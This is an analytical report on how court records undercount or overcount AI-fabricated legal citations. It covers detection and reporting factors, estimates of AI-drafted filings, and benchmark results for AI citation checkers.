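A judge who finds a fake citation does not have to write about it, and can instead ignore that authority, raise the matter at a hearing or accept a corrected brief. The judges in *Noland* called the appeal "unremarkable" in most respects and wrote that it would not normally warrant publication. They published the opinion as a warning, partly because no California court had yet addressed the issue. The next California judge who receives a similar brief can cite *Noland* and has less reason to publish another warning.

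Even when judges write about the errors, they may leave out details a researcher would need. The *Perez-Castillo* judges deliberately omitted the false citations and quotations "to avoid memorializing errors", and referred readers to the original brief on the court's docket. The omission is sensible after what happened with the invented *Varghese* opinion, but anyone who wants to classify the errors has to obtain the brief.

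Judges may also leave open where the errors came from. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's fees, over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the judges did not expressly find that AI was responsible. They held that the source did not matter, because a lawyer must read every citation however it was generated. If other judges take that approach and stop discussing AI at all, their decisions will no longer meet Charlotin's first condition, and his count could fall even if courts find just as many fake cases.

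In *Dec*, it was unclear where the invented cases came from. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible because the errors were few and concerned an undisputed point. If she was right, an earlier brief contained the same invented cases, and its readers may never have noticed them.

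Decisions also come months after courts raise the errors. The *Perez-Castillo* judges raised them in a January 23, 2026 order and ruled on June 1. Aycock ordered the *Withers* lawyers to explain themselves on December 10, 2025 and sanctioned them six months later. Charlotin lists some cases at the earlier stage, which shortens the delay. But a count by date of final decision partly reflects the models and habits of the previous year.

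### Why small firms dominate the record

The lawyers in the record mostly practice alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the size of each firm in the 114 US lawyer cases she took from Charlotin's database. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms and government offices. Sixty-five were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Together these made up 90% of the total. Eleven firms were larger, and two entries were government offices. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases (56%) and from the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were mostly bankruptcy, family and similar matters.

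Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small or solo practice that uses ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which would make AI attractive and checking difficult. This is plausible, but the 90% figure alone doesn't show that small firms make more errors than large ones, or even that they are more likely to end up in the database. That depends on how many filings firms of each size produce, which Pfefferkorn had no data on.

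Small firms outnumber large firms 9 to 1 among the recorded cases. If small firms wrote 90% of all filings by lawyers, a filing from a small firm would be as likely to end up in the database as one from a large firm. If they wrote 60%, the ratio among all filings would be only 1.5 to 1, so a small firm's filing would be six times as likely to end up there. If they wrote 95%, it would be about half as likely.

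Fabricated citations from small firms could be six times as likely to reach a decision as those from large firms, even if the AI makes mistakes equally often for both. Compared with large firms, small firms might be twice as likely to draft with AI, one and a half times as likely to miss an error, and twice as likely to face an opponent who notices it (2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6). Only the second factor reflects carelessness. The third depends on how closely opponents check, and it could easily be lower for small firms if they mostly face other small firms.

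The figures for plaintiffs and defendants may not be directly comparable, even though nearly every lawsuit has both. One side may file more briefs or check the other's citations more thoroughly. A company or public body defending a claim can often afford lawyers with large research budgets, who might catch a plaintiff's fake citation more often than the plaintiff's lawyer would catch theirs.

Researchers could test this by splitting the cases by who found the error. If plaintiffs made a much smaller share of the errors that judges found on their own than of those that opponents found, scrutiny by defendants would probably explain part of the gap. Pfefferkorn included errors that opponents or courts had reported but did not count the two groups separately.

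Being caught once also makes a lawyer more likely to be caught again. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some of these lawyers may have made more errors. But the *Billups* judge ordered the sanctioned lawyers to send the decision to every judge in their pending cases, a step that NYSBA notes could invite closer scrutiny. Repeat offenders may therefore be overrepresented compared with equally careless lawyers who have not yet been caught.

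### Why detection changes over time

Publicity, better checking tools and new rules all affect how many errors people notice. Most of them raise the count by making opponents and judges more likely to catch errors, but also lower it by making filers more likely to catch their own before filing.

The effect of citation checkers on the number of recorded cases depends on who uses them. The *Dec* judges reminded lawyers that they can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check the citations. A filer who does this can remove an error before anyone else sees it, which lowers the number of recorded cases, whereas a check by the opponent or the court raises it. Liu and colleagues found that the AI checkers they tested were limited by restricted access to legal data, and that GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps to check one excerpt from a brief. People without database subscriptions,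 including many pro se litigants, are therefore less able to check their own filings than a well-equipped opponent is. Better tools could raise the pro se share of recorded cases even if AI became no less reliable for pro se litigants.

Judges are pressing opposing lawyers to find and report fabricated citations. Lawyers have no formal duty to police the other side's filings, according to UIC Law Library, but the judge in a 2025 Texas case, *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, wrote that the court expects all parties to report such errors. The *Billups* judge used similar words. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* argues that *Noland* added a financial reason to check, since a lawyer who misses the fabrications may lose the chance to recover fees. This pressure should increase *o*, but recorded cases won't necessarily rise as much, because some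 opponents will contact the filer first, as the one in *Prince Global* did.

New rules mostly apply to the filer. Since June 1, 2026, New York's court system has allowed AI in preparing court papers without requiring anyone to disclose it. A model rule, which individual judges can adopt or ignore, requires lawyers to check independently that their filings contain no fictitious material. Demir reports that California's State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed treating a signature on a filing as a representation that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Such rules should persuade some filers to check, which could reduce the number of faulty filings. They also give judges a specific violation to write about when a filer does not check, which could increase the share of faulty filings that leads to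 a decision.

The next table uses the invented first-year figures from earlier, in which 10,000 AI-assisted drafts contained an error. That number, the model, and the amount of AI use are the same in every row.

| What changes | Filer misses the error (*m*) | Someone notices (*d*) | A decision reports it and a list finds it (*r*) | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 25% | 500 |
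| More filers check | 25% | 40% | 25% | 250 |
| More opponents and courts check | 50% | 80% | 25% | 1,000 |
| Everyone checks more | 25% | 80% | 25% | 500 |
| Judges write about half as many errors | 50% | 40% | 12.5% | 250 |

The number of recorded cases ranges from 250 to 1,000 with the same model. When everyone checks more, the count stays at 500, even though the number of faulty filings that reach the courts falls from 5,000 to 2,500. Recorded cases could therefore stay flat even if lawyers' behavior improved a lot. Charlotin attributes the decline he reports for 2026 to better models and tools, but it could also come from more careful filers or from judges who mention fabricated citations less often.

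### Careless users or unreliable models

Judges generally blame the person who signed the filing. The *Dec* judges wrote that, whatever the future of AI in litigation, their concern was with trained lawyers who fail to check their citations. The *Noland* judges quoted another court's view that the problem is "entirely preventable by competent counsel". A reader could conclude from these statements that the court record measures users' carelessness and has little to do with models.

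The claim is partly right, because if every filer checked every citation, *m* would be zero and there would be no recorded cases, however often models invented citations. The record can't show what happens to careful users or how many errors they had to remove, because those errors never reach a court.

But the number of recorded cases would also be close to zero if models never invented citations, because people rarely fabricate them and even careless lawyers would file accurate ones. When Liu and colleagues gave the same drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, the per-citation error rate ranged from about 25% for early versions to 1.23% for the best one. If errors are independent, a draft with ten citations would contain at least one fabrication about 94% of the time at the higher rate and 12% at the lower. Equally careless users would therefore file far fewer faulty briefs with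 the better model.

Carelessness also depends partly on the product. The lawyer in *Noland* and one of those in *Withers* said they had not known that AI could make up authority. Aycock replied, quoting *Fletcher*, that ignorance is no longer an excuse. That settles who should pay the fine, but how much people check still depends on how much they trust the tool. Demir mentions an October 2026 federal court review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Users have more reason to trust a legal publisher's specialized product than a general chatbot. Pfefferkorn argues that companies share the responsibility and should not oversell their tools. If a model's error rate halved and its users became twice as likely to skip the check, the number of faulty filings would stay the same.

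Comparing products doesn't separate the two influences either. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. ChatGPT might lead because it invents more cases, because more lawyers use it, or because its users check less. Ranking the products by reliability would require knowing how many filings lawyers drafted with each one and how many of those lawyers looked up the citations before signing.

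## How many filings are written with AI

Calculating a rate from recorded cases requires the number of filings that people draft with AI, which is *N* × *a* in the formula for recorded cases. Researchers have tried to estimate this number by running court documents through software that looks for AI-written text and by asking lawyers what tools they use.

### AI text in federal complaints

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. Pro se litigants accounted for about 11% of the cases until 2023, but their share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Their cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

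These figures help estimate *N* but don't show who used AI. To find out, Shah and Levy sampled complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, until they had 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran the text through a commercial detector from Pangram Labs and counted a complaint as a hit if the detector gave any probability above zero that AI had written some of it.

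| Year of complaint | Flagged | Share | 95% range for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and pro se litigants. It comes from RECAP, a public archive of federal court documents that users of a browser extension upload as they read them. Those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so pro se complaints are scarce in the archive. Shah and Levy point out that if pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints written with AI is higher than the study's figures.

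*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines only pro se litigants, using 12,842 of their complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025. The complaints come from civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory", two areas where self-representation had grown especially fast. Instead of using a commercial detector, the study measures three features that earlier research associates with AI prose: sentences of similar length, a high density of words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It ranks the complaints on each feature and flags those whose average rank is above the 75th percentile.

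Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracted the share of complaints above the threshold before ChatGPT's release from the share after it. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points for complaints on court templates, which leave less room for AI prose. For the freely written complaints, the difference was 15.4 points with a looser threshold and 10.3 points with a stricter one.

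The subtraction removes a constant error, but it can't correct for a change in who files. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. If newcomers write differently from repeat filers even without AI, an influx of newcomers would also raise the flagged share. One of Cohen-Sasson's checks makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The share of complaints that scored high on all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, much more than the rise in each feature alone would predict. Another check found that the flagged share rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because almost anything that grew steadily over those three years would have done the same.

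In Shah and Levy's sample, 30 of the 600 complaints from 2023 to 2025 (5%) were flagged as written with AI. Cohen-Sasson's figure for nearly the same period is 13.9%, almost three times as high. The gap could be due to heavier AI use by pro se litigants or to the different methods.

### The dispute over Shah and Levy's findings

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique from July 2026, argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other reasons for the rise in self-representation. US household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who are behind on their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies had also cut back on lawsuits on behalf of consumers and civil rights plaintiffs. Self-representation had also risen after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots could help people write filings.

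The debt explanation also has a problem, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly end up in court as defendants. Shah and Levy found that the number of pro se defendants had fallen from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of pro se plaintiffs had nearly doubled. The retreat of federal agencies fits that pattern better, since people may sue for themselves when the government no longer sues for them.

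Shah and Cohen-Sasson defended the AI explanation in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Shah said the results fit only a large technological shift and the timing matched the release of powerful models. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts replied that nobody had shown that AI leads people to file lawsuits they otherwise would not have. Shah and Levy's paper explicitly disclaims any estimate of a causal effect, so it is more cautious than either the critique or Shah's remark suggests.

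This argument matters a great deal for court policy but much less for an error rate, because the denominator should include every filing drafted with AI, even if the person would have sued anyway. Tashea accepts that people are probably using AI more to draft filings.

Georgetown Law's objections to the detector directly affect the estimate of how many filings are written with AI. Pangram's method is proprietary, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal documents. Georgetown Law also cites research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

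Shah and Levy checked for false positives on legal text by including 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. A detector that flagged only one of those is unlikely to have flagged 36 of 200 complaints from 2026 by mistake. The check is less convincing for pro se litigants, because the archive has so few of their complaints. (Georgetown Law wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented.) There is no similar check for false negatives, such as chatbot drafts that a lawyer rewrote, which would make the flagged share too low.

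### What lawyers say they use

Surveys give much higher figures. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on more than 700 respondents. In Law360 Pulse's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of lawyers at firms said they used AI at least once a week. The share who used it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Younger lawyers don't obviously use AI more than older ones. The NALP Foundation (2026), which studies legal careers, surveyed 1,302 people who graduated from US law schools in 2022. Of these, 48% used AI frequently or occasionally, 30% rarely and 22% never.

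These percentages are shares of people, so they don't estimate *a*, which is a share of filings. A lawyer who uses AI every day may use it for email and never for a brief.

LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals that the legal technology company 8am conducted in the fall of 2025. The share who used general-purpose AI had risen from 31% to 69% since the previous survey, and 43% of those users drafted documents with it, which is about 30% of all respondents (69% × 43%). The survey doesn't show what share of their documents they drafted with AI, or how many of those documents they filed in court.

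The 8am respondents, like the lawyers in the recorded cases, mostly worked in small firms, with 95% in firms of 20 lawyers or fewer. Greater AI use may not explain why small firms dominate those cases, since 58% of respondents in firms with more than 20 lawyers said their firm had adopted general-purpose AI tools, compared with 46% of all respondents. However, only about one respondent in twenty worked at a firm that large, and the adoption figures may miss lawyers practicing alone who use ChatGPT without formally adopting it.

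Many lawyers use AI to find cases rather than to write. Among the 2022 US graduates who use AI, 57% gave legal research as a main reason, according to the ABA Journal. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) describes a similar survey of Canadian graduates. Among those who used AI at law firms, 54% used it for legal research and 41% used it to draft documents.

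Text detectors can miscount the filings whose citations came from AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases and then writes the brief without help can file invented citations in entirely human prose. That brief should be included in the total used to calculate the rate of fabricated citations, but a detector would leave it out. If another lawyer finds all the cases in a law library and has a chatbot polish the sentences, a detector might flag the brief even though AI had no part in choosing its citations.

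### Complaints cite less case law than briefs

Both detector studies sampled complaints, but fabricated citations mostly appear in briefs and motions. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and the argument about precedent usually comes later, for example when the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case. The free-form complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study had a median of roughly four to six legal citations per 1,000 words, counting statutes and regulations as well as cases. By comparison, the opening brief in *Noland* had 23 quotations from cases. Bloomberg Government describes a New York order in which magistrate judge Lee Dunst found five nonexistent cases in a single motion, over what Dunst called a routine matter of civil procedure.

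If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being fabricated, a complaint that cites three cases has about a 3% chance of containing a fabrication, and a brief that cites thirty has about a 26% chance. The number of AI-drafted briefs therefore matters much more than the number of AI-drafted complaints, but neither study counted AI-drafted briefs.

AI use may also differ between the stages of a case. Someone who wrote a complaint unaided may turn to a chatbot after receiving a motion full of unfamiliar case law. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a defense lawyer recalls pro se opponents answering her filings within an hour.

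The number of documents per case has also grown. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items on a court's list of everything that happens in a case. Before ChatGPT, pro se cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3, an increase of 38%. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Docket entries include the court's own orders and scheduling notices, so they are only a rough guide to the number of briefs. Still, counting new lawsuits probably understates how much *N* has grown.

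Both studies cover only federal trial courts. Shah and Levy note that state and municipal courts handle more than 90% of US civil litigation, and in June 2026 about a third of Charlotin's US entries came from state courts. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of AI use in those courts.

### The "one in 41,000" figure

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares 955 US cases from Charlotin's list with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 that are in the Docket Alarm database. It reports a rate across all US courts of one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. (Dividing 40 million by 955 gives nearly 42,000.) The 40 million cases contain around 200 million filings, so the rate would be about one per 210,000 filings.

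Clio acknowledges that the 955 cases include only hallucinations that someone caught, and that the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Both problems make the rate too low. The 40 million also go back to the start of 2023, when the detector flagged 1% of complaints, and presumably include many suits in which nobody argued about precedent. According to Georgetown Law, debt collection is the country's fastest-growing type of case, and the companies that sue aim to win by default.

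If people used AI in 10% of the 40 million cases, and half of the cases with a hallucination ended up on Charlotin's list, about one in 2,100 AI-assisted cases would contain a hallucination. If people used AI in only 2% of the cases, and one in twenty cases with a hallucination ended up on the list, the rate would be one in 42. Clio's data fit both sets of assumptions equally well.

In federal courts alone, Shah and Levy's figures imply about 247,000 civil cases in fiscal year 2025 (41,490 divided by 16.8%). If the detector would flag the initial complaint in 10.5% of them, that makes about 26,000 flagged complaints. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, reports 524 recorded US cases for 2025. If two thirds of those were federal, as on Charlotin's list in June 2026, there was roughly one recorded federal case for every 75 flagged complaints.

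This figure isn't an error rate either, because some of the recorded cases were appeals or bankruptcies, which are not among the 247,000, and others began with a complaint that a person wrote without AI. It also excludes errors that nobody caught. It is more than 500 times Clio's rate, mainly because the denominator no longer includes tens of millions of cases without detectable AI text.

Clio has since updated its article, raising the number of recorded cases worldwide from around 1,400 to around 1,600, but it left the United States number at 955 and the rate at one in 41,000.

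### Comparing growth from 2024 to 2026

Estimates of growth may be more reliable than estimates of levels. If the detector misses half of all AI-drafted complaints every year, the flagged share is always too low but still grows at the right rate. That rate could then help show whether recorded cases have grown faster than AI-drafted filings.

Langham counts 37 recorded US cases in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 1,170. Shah and Levy's figures imply a filing volume of about 217,000 federal civil cases in fiscal year 2024 and 247,000 in 2025, and the table's estimate for 2026 applies the same percentage growth again. The last row is the growth in recorded cases divided by the growth in the two rows below the recorded cases row.

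| | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded US cases | × 14.2 | × 2.2 | × 31.7 |
| Share of complaints flagged | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.1 |
| Federal civil cases | × 1.14 | × 1.14 (assumed) | × 1.29 |
| Growth left over | × 4.1 | × 1.1 | × 4.8 |

Over the two years, AI-flagged filings grew nearly sevenfold, while recorded cases grew almost 32-fold, or 4.8 times as much. The yearly counts in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) imply similar growth for lawyers' cases alone, about 33-fold on an annualized basis.

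The factor of 4.8 is very imprecise because it depends on seven flagged complaints in 2024 and 36 in 2026. Given sampling error alone, the true flagged share could have grown anywhere from about twofold to elevenfold, which would put the factor anywhere between 2 and 10. If the number of briefs per case also rose by 38%, as docket entries in pro se cases did, the factor drops from 4.8 to about 3.5.

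Nearly all of the unexplained growth happened between 2024 and 2025. Part of it may come from Charlotin's weaker coverage of decisions made before he started his list. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reported a sevenfold increase in 2025, based on a separate analysis of court opinions and orders. That figure dates from October, before the year was over, but replacing the table's 14.2 with 7 would reduce the 4.1 to about 2.

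The result for 2025 to 2026 depends on the delay between a filing and the decision about it. If that delay were a full year, the 2.2-fold rise in recorded cases from 2025 to 2026 should be compared with the roughly 3.4-fold growth in AI-drafted filings from 2024 to 2025. Recorded cases would then have grown more slowly than AI-drafted filings, and the ratio of the two growth factors would be 0.7 instead of 1.1.

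Even a precise figure for AI use would not isolate the effect of the models themselves. Dividing the growth in listed cases by the growth in filings and AI use removes *N* and *a* at best. The result still combines changes in four other factors: how often drafts contain errors (*e*), how often filers miss them (*m*), how often anyone notices (*d*), and how often a noticed error ends up on a list (*r*). Changes in how people use a model can also raise *e* when the model itself stays the same. For example, if people let a model add more citations to each document, more documents will contain a fabrication at the same per-citation error rate. Cohen-Sasson's flagged free-form complaints had a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the unflagged ones from the same period.

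Suppose that between 2024 and 2026 better models halved *e*, *d* rose 2.4-fold, *r* rose fourfold, and filers checked as often as before. Recorded cases would then show 4.8-fold unexplained growth (0.5 × 2.4 × 4). The growth would be the same if the models had become twice as error-prone, *d* had risen 2.4-fold and *r* had not changed (2 × 2.4 × 1).

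## Which kinds of error get caught

The detection rate *d* differs from one type of error to another, so court decisions will overrepresent the errors that are easy to notice.

### Five types of citation error

Liu and colleagues divide false citations into five types, based on errors that courts have discussed. The examples in this table come from real filings.

| Type | Example | What a checker needs |
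|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A pro se plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | A case database |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A case database |
| Wrong pincite | A brief in *United States v. Esquenazi* cited pages 815-16 of a decision instead of page 809 | The decision, with official page numbers |
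| False quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' inherent powers that is not in *Chambers v. NASCO* | The text of the decision |
| Misrepresentation | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying defamatory statements that the decision does not discuss | The text of the decision, and time to read it |

The *Esquenazi* brief dates from before language models, so its mistake was human. Liu and colleagues illustrate wrong pincites (citations to specific pages) with an Ohio case in which a lawyer gave no page numbers and the court warned that it would disregard such citations. The lists have no category for wrong page numbers, apparently because judges so rarely write about them. Charlotin sorts errors into fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented and outdated material. In June 2026 Lexis was planning four labels, according to UNC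 Law Library: an invented citation, an invented case name with an unrelated real citation, an invented quotation, and an invented holding (the legal conclusion that a case stands for).

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to find the first two types of error, while the other three require the text of the decision. A mismatched name is the easiest to prove, because the lookup returns a different case. A quotation can be checked by searching the decision for a few distinctive words. Checking a pincite requires a copy with the official page breaks, which free copies often lack.

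Misrepresentations take the most work to catch, and careful readers can disagree about them. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked three legal analysts whether citations supported the statements attached to them. They were unanimous on 17 of the 20 citations that all three labeled.

An authority can also be real, relevant and correctly quoted but still be the wrong one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who checked only that the rule exists and contains the 30-day limit would find nothing wrong.

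### The mix in the court record

In Demir's October 2026 figures, 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Demir gives no totals for the other types. Burton found fabricated cases or citations in 91% of 342 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 (*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*).

Charlotin's individual entries give a more detailed picture. This table covers the 50 entries dated January 9 to 23, 2026.

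| Type of error | Entries | Share of the 50 | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material | 47 | 94% | 92 |
| Misrepresented material | 17 | 34% | 38 |
| False quotations | 10 | 20% | 22 |
| Outdated law | 2 | 4% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 22 entries list more than one type of error. Of the others, 26 list only fabricated material and two list only false quotations. All 17 entries with a misrepresentation also list another type of error. Sixteen of them list a fabrication, and the other, *Tolbert v. State*, lists false quotations.

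Several things could explain why misrepresentations almost never appear alone. Models may tend to fabricate cases and misrepresent real ones in the same draft. A judge who has found one fake case may also read the real ones more closely. And a judge who finds only a strained reading of a real case may treat it as a weak argument, as judges did before chatbots, and never mention AI, in which case the decision would not qualify for Charlotin's list.

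Misrepresentations may not be counted even when someone finds them. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether a pro se plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. His entry for the case lists one fabrication and no misrepresentations.

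Filevine, a legal software company, also reports that court orders did not always list every defect in the filings. It ran its own product on faulty filings from 68 federal cases in which courts had sanctioned or admonished lawyers. The software flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations for review and classed 8.4% as severe. Filevine, which sells the software, did not measure how many of the flags were false alarms, so neither percentage is an error rate.

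The mix of errors shows no clear change since 2023. The five earliest entries, from April to June 2023, all involve something fabricated, but five are too few to give a meaningful share. Burton's 91% for the period up to October 2025 is close to the 94% in January 2026. In Social Science Space, Ruohonen also found that fabricated citations were the most common type through mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

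The share with misrepresentations was 34% in the January entries and 42% in Demir's figures for the whole list. With only 50 January entries, sampling error alone gives a range of about 22% to 48%, so the difference is weak evidence of an increase. Entries without any fabricated case aren't new either. For *Martin v. Taylor County*, from March 2024, Charlotin lists one false quotation and nine misrepresentations of legal rules.

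### Testing software on planted errors

Court decisions can't show how many errors of each type everyone missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in real briefs, since they then know what there is to find. Liu and colleagues did this to test AI citation checkers. Of the 1,300 entries in their data set, LePhantomCite, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, half of them with planted errors. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case had held, taken from an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked these 300 against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

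They planted each type of error differently:

- For non-existent citations, they used random numbers and the names of reporters that do not exist.
- For mismatched names, they replaced either the name or the reporter citation with that of another real case.
- For wrong pincites, they substituted an earlier page of the same decision.
- For false quotations, a language model replaced a word or two with synonyms. In one brief, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".
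- For misrepresentations, a language model changed the meaning of the stated holding.

The checkers worked as agents, with the model choosing its own next step, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. They could look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, read and search the opinions, and search the web. This table shows recall, the share of the errors in the test set that a model found, for three of the models.

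| Type of error | Number in the full data set | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched case name | 189 | 100% | 100% | 84.2% |
| False quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 42.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 51.1% |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 26.4% |

All three models did best on errors that needed only a lookup to catch. The weaker models fell much further behind on errors that required reading the decision. GPT-5 spent more of its steps than any other model searching inside opinions it had already found.

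The 100% detection rate for non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks. One planted citation was "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which refers to a reporter series that has never been published, so a checker could reject it without looking for the case. Chatbots usually invent more plausible citations, such as the one for *Varghese*, which used a real reporter.

Recall also ignores false alarms. Precision, the share of a checker's flags that point to real errors, was only 40.8% for GPT-5, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. The best balance came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8. It found fewer errors than GPT-5 (62.8% against 84.4%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. The F1 score combines the two measures:

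F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 68.8% for Claude Code and 55.0% for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so these scores don't show what the best checkers can do now.

The test also differs from checking a whole filing. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts, sometimes because it kept repeating a search that had found nothing. More than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking when it ran out of steps.

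Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to missing page numbers. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. That can't be the only reason, because Verma gave models the text of the cited page and they still missed many wrong pincites. Verma had 14 model configurations read a passage from a court opinion or brief and decide whether the cited material supported it. The models detected 93% to 100% of the cases that Verma had replaced with unrelated ones, but when only the page number was wrong, they detected the error 37% to 61% of the time for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic.

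Some of those misses may have been correct answers, since the substituted page can support the statement by chance. The analysts' judgments matched Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Models that found more wrong pincites often flagged more correct ones too. On court opinions, GPT-4o found 60.6% of the wrong pincites but also flagged 34.9% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.5% and flagged 4.1%. If 20 of 1,000 citations had a wrong page number, GPT-4o would find about 12 of them and flag about 342 correct citations, while Opus 4.6 would find about 7 and flag about 40. A court that used either model would spend most of its checking time on correct citations.

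### Real cases that look invented

Many false alarms in the Princeton test came from gaps in free databases. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Liu and colleagues had not altered any of these, so any flag on them was a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

Most of the citations missing from CourtListener had Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 looked up the number and got no result, then searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case, and concluded that the case was real.

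The gaps in CourtListener are large enough to distort an audit. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appeals briefs, and 2,854 of them were not on CourtListener. An auditor who counted every missing citation as fabricated would have calculated a fabrication rate of about 10% in briefs written before ChatGPT existed.

Judges can check Westlaw or Lexis, so this mistake is probably uncommon in their decisions. It is a bigger problem for people without subscriptions, since commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Canadian opponents may therefore notice a larger share of invented cases than American ones do, which would make comparing the two countries' counts misleading.

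### Errors from before language models

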